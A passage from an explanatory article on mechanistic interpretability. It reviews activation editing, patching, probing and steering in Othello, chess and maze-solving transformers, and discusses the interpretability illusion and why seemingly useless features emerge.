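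- **Adding** moves the activation along the direction by a chosen amount α: x′ = x + αv
- **Removing** sets the value to zero: x′ = x − (v·x)v
- **Patching** copies the value from a run on input A into a run on input B: x_B′ = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v

Suppose the value along the D4 direction is 2 when the disc there belongs to the opponent and −2 when it belongs to the player to move. To change −2 to 2, a researcher can patch in the value from a game where the disc is the opponent's, or add 4. Adding 10 would give 8, which no real game produces. Removing the direction gives 0, which later layers may not treat as "unknown", because they have never received 0 for an occupied square either.

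*Amnesic Probing* (2020) erases a property such as part of speech from a language model's activations and measures how much its word predictions change. The main finding is that a property can be easy to decode even though the model doesn't use it for prediction. Removing one direction may leave copies of the information along others, so it makes sense to train a new probe after each removal and repeat until probes can no longer decode the property.

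Patching can also replace a whole component's activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation taken from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. In their Sudoku test, Kniazev and Fijalkow patched along three directions.

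A successful edit is most convincing when the property predicts a specific change in the output. If an edit changes the colour of an Othello disc, some moves should become legal, others illegal, and the rest should stay as they were. Success shows that the edit is enough to change the output at that layer and on those inputs, but not that the model normally relies on the edited direction. Removing the direction comes closer to testing reliance, because a loss of performance means that the model needed something the edit destroyed.

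A failed edit is harder to interpret. The model may not use the direction, but the edit may also have been too weak or at the wrong layer, or later layers may have recovered the information from somewhere else. The property may also be irrelevant to the next output for that input.

### Changing discs in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT part of a game, chose a square, and adjusted the activation until their nonlinear probe read a different disc there:

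x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's output is from the edited board, and the gradient ∂L/∂x gives the direction in which changing x changes L fastest. They used this gradient to edit x at the latest move, from layer 4 to the last layer. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit, adding the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer.

Both teams compared the model's top N predictions with the N moves that would be legal on the edited board. They counted illegal moves on the list and legal moves missing from it:

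| Edit | Average errors, no edit | Average errors, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Li: change a disc, board reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li: change a disc, board unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda: change a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda: edit a position after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Nanda: subtract the "flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The two lists have the same length, so every illegal move on the model's list displaces a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 therefore means that at most 5% of the edited boards had any error. The result is most impressive for the unreachable boards, because no game in training could have led to them, and a model that the edit had merely disrupted would be unlikely to pick exactly the legal moves.

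Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned to predict good moves.

The board representation doesn't explain every prediction, though. Nanda and colleagues applied the final linear map to earlier layers to find where the correct moves first appeared. From about move 30, the model often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits still worked in those positions, so the model uses the board there too. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also have simpler circuits for the late game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move.

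### Probes from a different game

Chawla and colleagues tested whether one model can use the same board representation for two sets of rules. They trained transformers of Othello-GPT's size on 40 million games, half from each of two games. Classic is ordinary Othello, and there are three variants:

- **NoMidFlip:** A move flips only the outermost two of the discs it traps.
- **DelFlank:** A move is legal next to any of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour.
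- **Iago:** The rules are those of Othello, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled.

They trained separate linear probes for each game in a mixed model. To edit a board, they added a probe's weight vector, multiplied by five, at all eight layers, using either that game's probe or the corresponding one from the other game. Edits with the other game's probes worked nearly as well as edits with the game's own, although the paper gives the error rates only as a chart. This is expected for Classic and NoMidFlip, because the cosine similarity between their matching directions was about 0.95 in the early and late layers, but less expected for Classic and DelFlank, where it was only about 0.67.

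Chawla and colleagues conclude that the board representation is shared. The strength of the edits may also help explain the result. If the directions have length 1, adding 5 times a direction whose cosine with the matched direction is 0.67 moves the activation by 3.35 along the matched direction and 3.7 perpendicular to it. Both edits would succeed if moving 3 along the matched direction were enough to change a disc and later layers ignored the perpendicular part. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that editing every layer may be stronger than necessary and that they had not fully optimised the factor of 5. Repeating the comparison at lower strengths would show whether matched probes have an advantage.

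They also looked for a rotation that would map one game's directions onto the other's. For Classic and DelFlank, the rotation raised the cosine similarity above 0.90 in most layers. The baseline is 0.68, because rotations in 512 dimensions have enough freedom to align even random directions that well.

The rotation result is strongest for Iago. Rotation raised the cosine between the Classic and Iago directions from 0.03, no better than chance, to 0.98. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a single rotation to activations from paired Classic and Iago games. When they ran the model on a Classic game and rotated the activations at any one layer except the last, the model predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Unlike an edit to one disc, this changes the whole activation at once, and later layers can still use the result.

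### Which rules apply

A shared board is a problem when the rules disagree, because many openings are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found that the directions for the two games differ most on the squares where the rules most often disagree. At layer 8, the probability of disagreement predicted the difference between the directions with an R² of 0.95.

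The model also has a separate signal for which game it is following. Chawla and colleagues traced it to the MLP in layer 4, one attention head in layer 5 and the MLP in layer 5. They steered these components towards one game or the other on openings consistent with both games, and looked only at moves legal in exactly one of them. Steering towards Classic raised Classic's share of the probability from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. As a control, they steered the next most important head in layer 5 along its own learned direction, which left the share unchanged. This control is stricter than random noise because it uses the same kind of component and a direction learned by the same procedure.

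Switching off the circuit lowered the total probability of legal moves only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964, but it raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A researcher who looked only at average legality could easily have concluded that the circuit was unimportant.

The best layer for this kind of edit also depended on the games. For Classic and NoMidFlip, adding the game direction worked at layer 5. For Classic and DelFlank, it had essentially no effect at layer 5 but a strong one at layers 2 and 3. On openings legal in both games, DelFlank's board probes were only about 67% accurate at layer 5, against 99% for Classic's. Steering towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised its probes' accuracy to 77.4%, so the early edit changed the board the model later computed. Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once.

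### Erasing chess pieces

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, edited a 12-layer transformer trained on 94 million online chess games. In each test position, they found the piece that the model favoured moving next and erased it. If the model was about to move a white bishop from C1, for example, they subtracted the linear probe's direction for "white bishop on C1". They then added up the probability the model gave to moves that were legal without that piece.

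| Edit | Average probability on moves legal without the piece |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Linear probe on the activations | 88.8% |
| Directions obtained through SAEs | Slightly above 41.0% |

The abstract describes 88% and 41% as success rates, but they are average probabilities, not shares of edits that worked. The model already scores 41.0% with no edit, because it assigns about 60% of the probability to its most likely move and most of the rest to moves that remain legal. The SAE edits therefore barely improved on making no edit. The linear edits closed about four fifths of the gap between 41.0% and the model's 99.7% score on an unedited board.

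General disruption doesn't explain the linear result. Random vectors of the same length left the model's top prediction unchanged 98.75% of the time, while the probe edits left it unchanged only 0.05% of the time.

However, a high score does not prove that the edit erased the piece. An edit that only blocked the model's most probable move would also score close to 100%, because that move's probability would spread over the remaining moves, nearly all of which are legal. A high Othello score is harder to get this way, because missing a move that has just become legal lowers the score.

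One of the chess examples is more informative. After White's pawn moves to E4 and Black's to D5, the model assigned a 75.8% probability to capturing on D5. Davis and colleagues then edited the model's representation to put Black's pawns on D7 and E5 instead of D5 and E7. This left White's pawn on E4 with no legal move, and the model assigned almost no probability to moving it. The edit did not change the representation of the white pawn, so the model must have used the positions of the black pawns.

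### Reading and editing at different layers

Davis and colleagues' linear probes for the chess board reached their highest accuracy, 95%, at layers 7 and 8. Edits to the model's board representation worked best between layers 3 and 7, even though the probes were only 90% accurate at layer 3, and became less effective after layer 7. Before layer 3, the model has not yet computed enough of the board. In the late layers, it has already used the board to choose a move, so editing the representation has less effect. This pattern also counts against the idea that the edits merely blocked a move, since blocking a move should work well in late layers too.

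A researcher who edited the layer with the most accurate probe could therefore miss much of the effect. Probe accuracy depends on what earlier layers have written, whereas the effect of an edit depends on what later layers still read.

Davis and colleagues also tried to make the model play from a later position in the same game by adding the activation from six tokens ahead to the current one. They call this a patch, but it didn't replace the current activation, so the model received a mixture of two boards. That may be why the average probability on moves legal in the later position was only 62.0%.

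### Why latents worked better in mazes

Setting a latent to a high value changed the route of maze-solving transformers in some cases, including 35% of the attempted additions in Stan. In chess, edits through SAEs did almost nothing. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- **The choice of latents:** Spies and colleagues picked one or two latents per connection with a decision tree and set the connection's latent to a value it had reached naturally. Davis and colleagues used all 12,288 latents at once. They either trained a probe on the latents or subtracted average latent values, then turned the result into a single direction.
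- **The property:** A maze connection is written out in the input, and one layer of attention gathers it at a semicolon. The model has to work out the position of a chess piece from the earlier moves, and chess latents often respond to combinations of pieces. Davis and colleagues' probes on latents were at most 88% accurate.
- **The edit:** Davis and colleagues' large tests only erased pieces. In the maze models, adding a connection worked better than removing one.

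The studies also scored interventions differently. The maze study required the right behaviour in the altered maze, while the chess study measured a probability that was already 41.0%. The two results therefore don't show whether SAEs or probes work better in general. Davis and colleagues attribute their result to SAE training, which rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents, whether or not those latents match pieces and squares.

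### Unusual activations, side effects and repair

Any edit can produce an activation that no real input would. Davis and colleagues scaled each edit to half the length of the normalised activation. Smaller edits had little or no effect, and edits more than ten times as large made the model output nonsense. Researchers who tune the strength until an edit works should also report the effect of edits along random or unrelated directions at the same strength, because disruption alone can change an answer.

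Edits also affect other features whose directions overlap with the chosen one. Adding α along v changes the value along another direction u by α(u·v). If the directions for D4 and E4 have a cosine of 0.3, adding 5 to D4 also adds 1.5 to E4. To limit this, Li and colleagues penalized changes in the probe's output for other squares.

The "flipped" edit in Othello may have had a side effect of this kind. The discs flipped by the latest move always belong to the player who just moved. That player is the opponent of the player to move, so every flipped disc is also "yours". If the two directions overlap, subtracting "flipped" also weakens "yours", and the edit could work even if the model doesn't use a separate feature for flips.

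Later layers can undo an edit. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at one layer, but the probe read the original colour again at the next. The model stopped restoring the original colour only after they repeated the edit at further layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that the model may still use information that earlier layers wrote, or that it may repair its computation after damage, as other researchers have observed in language models.

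Later layers can undo an edit made at a single layer, so a failed single-layer edit is poor evidence that the feature is unused. Editing every layer overcomes this but makes it harder to tell where the model uses the feature.

### The patching illusion

A patch can change the output in exactly the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use the patched direction. Makelov and colleagues show how this happens when the direction combines two unrelated parts:

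v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2

The disconnected part varies with the property but doesn't affect later layers. The dormant part can change the output, but its value is the same whether or not the property holds.

Suppose the activation is (2, 0) on input A and (−2, 0) on input B, where the numbers are the disconnected and dormant values. The direction v is (1, 1)/√2, so its values are √2 on A and −√2 on B. Patching from A into B gives

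(−2, 0) + 2√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 2)

The dormant value is now 2, although it was 0 on both inputs. Later layers read this value, so the output changes. The patch converted a difference between A and B in the disconnected part into a change in the dormant part.

Other patches reveal the problem in this example. Copying the whole activation from A gives (2, 0), which has no effect because the dormant value is still 0. Patching either part separately also has no effect. Therefore, a direction is suspicious if patching it has an effect only when the rest of the activation is not copied too.

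Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in two language tasks, one of which was recalling facts. Their method searches for the direction whose patch changes the output most, and such a search can build v out of the two parts. Patches to the neurons inside an MLP are especially prone to the illusion. In Othello-GPT, a matrix turns an MLP's 2,048 neurons into 512 numbers, so at least 1,536 dimensions of neuron activity don't affect the MLP's output, which leaves many disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the problem, and they give one example that survived further tests.

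The same mathematics applies to editing facts. Changing a model's weights in one layer can make it state a new fact even if that layer never stored the old one, so a successful edit doesn't show where the old fact was stored.

The example can also be read as two directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, that both vary with the property and whose effects on the dormant part normally cancel. On this reading, v does carry the property, and the patch only disturbs this cancellation. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such cancelling pairs, so they call at least some of the cases illusions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes their argument.

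As a safeguard, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) suggests dividing the activation into parts that vary as independently as possible. In the example, the values along the two directions are always equal, both √2 on A and both −√2 on B, but the patch produces √2 and −√2, which never occur together naturally. If the parts were independent, swapping one would usually give an activation that a real input could produce.

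The Othello and chess edits are less exposed to this illusion. Researchers made them in the residual stream, using directions trained to predict the board state rather than to change the output. A probe can still pick up disconnected directions, but its training doesn't favour adding a dormant one.

### Features that don't help with the next token

Many squares on an Othello board have no effect on which moves are legal next, yet probes can often decode them. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why training produces such features. They divide the training signal for a feature at a given position into three parts:

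- **Direct learning:** The feature helps to predict the next token.
- **Pre-caching:** Attention heads at later positions read the feature to predict later tokens.
- **Circuit sharing:** The same weights run at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others.

Rofin and colleagues first tested the idea on a simple artificial task. Each sequence has ten random tokens followed by ten tokens drawn from the most common of the first ten. Knowing which token is most common so far doesn't help predict the random tokens, but probes could decode it in that part of the sequence. When the researchers blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing during training, probes did substantially worse.

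They then trained a six-layer Othello model, fitted linear probes to it, and repeated the training with the same starting weights and data. At each step of the second run, they compared the probe direction's current value with its final one:

mismatch = ½(w·x_now − w·x_final)²

They calculated how much each part of the training signal reduced this mismatch and added up the results over training. A square counted as useful if changing its disc's colour would change the set of legal next moves. These are the 95% confidence intervals:

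| Source of the feature | Useful squares | Other occupied squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning contributes detectably only to useful squares. The model still learns the other squares, mainly through circuit sharing, but less well. Probes were more accurate on useful squares at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. Rofin and colleagues trained only one Othello model and limited the calculation to 16 central squares and every fourth move.

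An intervention can fail to change the next prediction even when the model uses the feature. If the disc on D4 has no bearing on the next move, changing the model's representation of it should not change the next prediction, even if the model tracks the board perfectly. The model may still need that information five moves later. To test such a feature, a researcher has to choose positions where it matters or look at later predictions.

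Rofin and colleagues did the latter with SAE latents in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They set one latent to zero at one token, then measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed for the next token (d₁) and for the tokens after it (d₂, d₃ and so on):

Q = (d₂ + d₃ + …)/d₁

A latent with a high Q mostly affects later predictions, so a test of the next token alone would make it look nearly unused. Among 14,565 latents, those related to code, mathematics or text structure were more likely than others to have a very high or very low Q.

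### The same state reached in different ways

Even when edits work, the model may not treat the board consistently. The Othello move sequences F5, D6, C3, D3, C4 and F5, D6, C4, D3, C3 lead to the same board, with White to move. A model that relied only on the board would make the same predictions in both games, both immediately and after any identical further moves. It would also have to distinguish different boards that currently allow the same moves.

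According to Rofin and colleagues, two studies by Vafa and colleagues, from 2024 and 2025, found that the world model in Othello transformers is fragile. It is most fragile for different boards that have the same legal next moves, as in the 2025 study's test with random labels.

One explanation is that the model represents squares less reliably when they don't matter yet, and two boards with the same legal moves often differ only in such squares. The successful Othello edits don't conflict with this, because their scores depend only on the next move. An edit to a square that doesn't affect that move counts as a success even if it does nothing, so the scores are weak evidence about how the model represents those squares.

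Davis and colleagues compared their chess model's final activations for different move sequences that led to the same position. The average cosine similarity was 0.04 higher than for unrelated sequences at the input and 0.70 higher after the last layer. They conclude that the representation does not depend on which moves led to the position. But the result shows only that activations for the same position are much more alike than those for arbitrary pairs of sequences. Sequences that reach the same position also tend to share most of their moves, so a fairer comparison would use sequences with equally similar moves that lead to different positions.

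Researchers can give a language model the same maze in two formats. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tested four commercial models, now superseded, on 50 mazes of each size. When prompted to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of 5 × 5 mazes given as lists of connections but only 34% of those given as grids of characters. Without that prompt, it solved 8% as lists and 34% as grids. GPT-5-mini, when prompted to reason, did about equally well in the two formats, solving 30% and 32%.

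The paper interprets the gap as evidence against a robust spatial world model. It examines the models' answers and written reasoning but not their activations, so the results can't show that a model represented the maze internally and failed to use it. Gemini may have misread the grid and never represented the right connections. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by probing for the same connections in both formats, using a model whose activations they can access.
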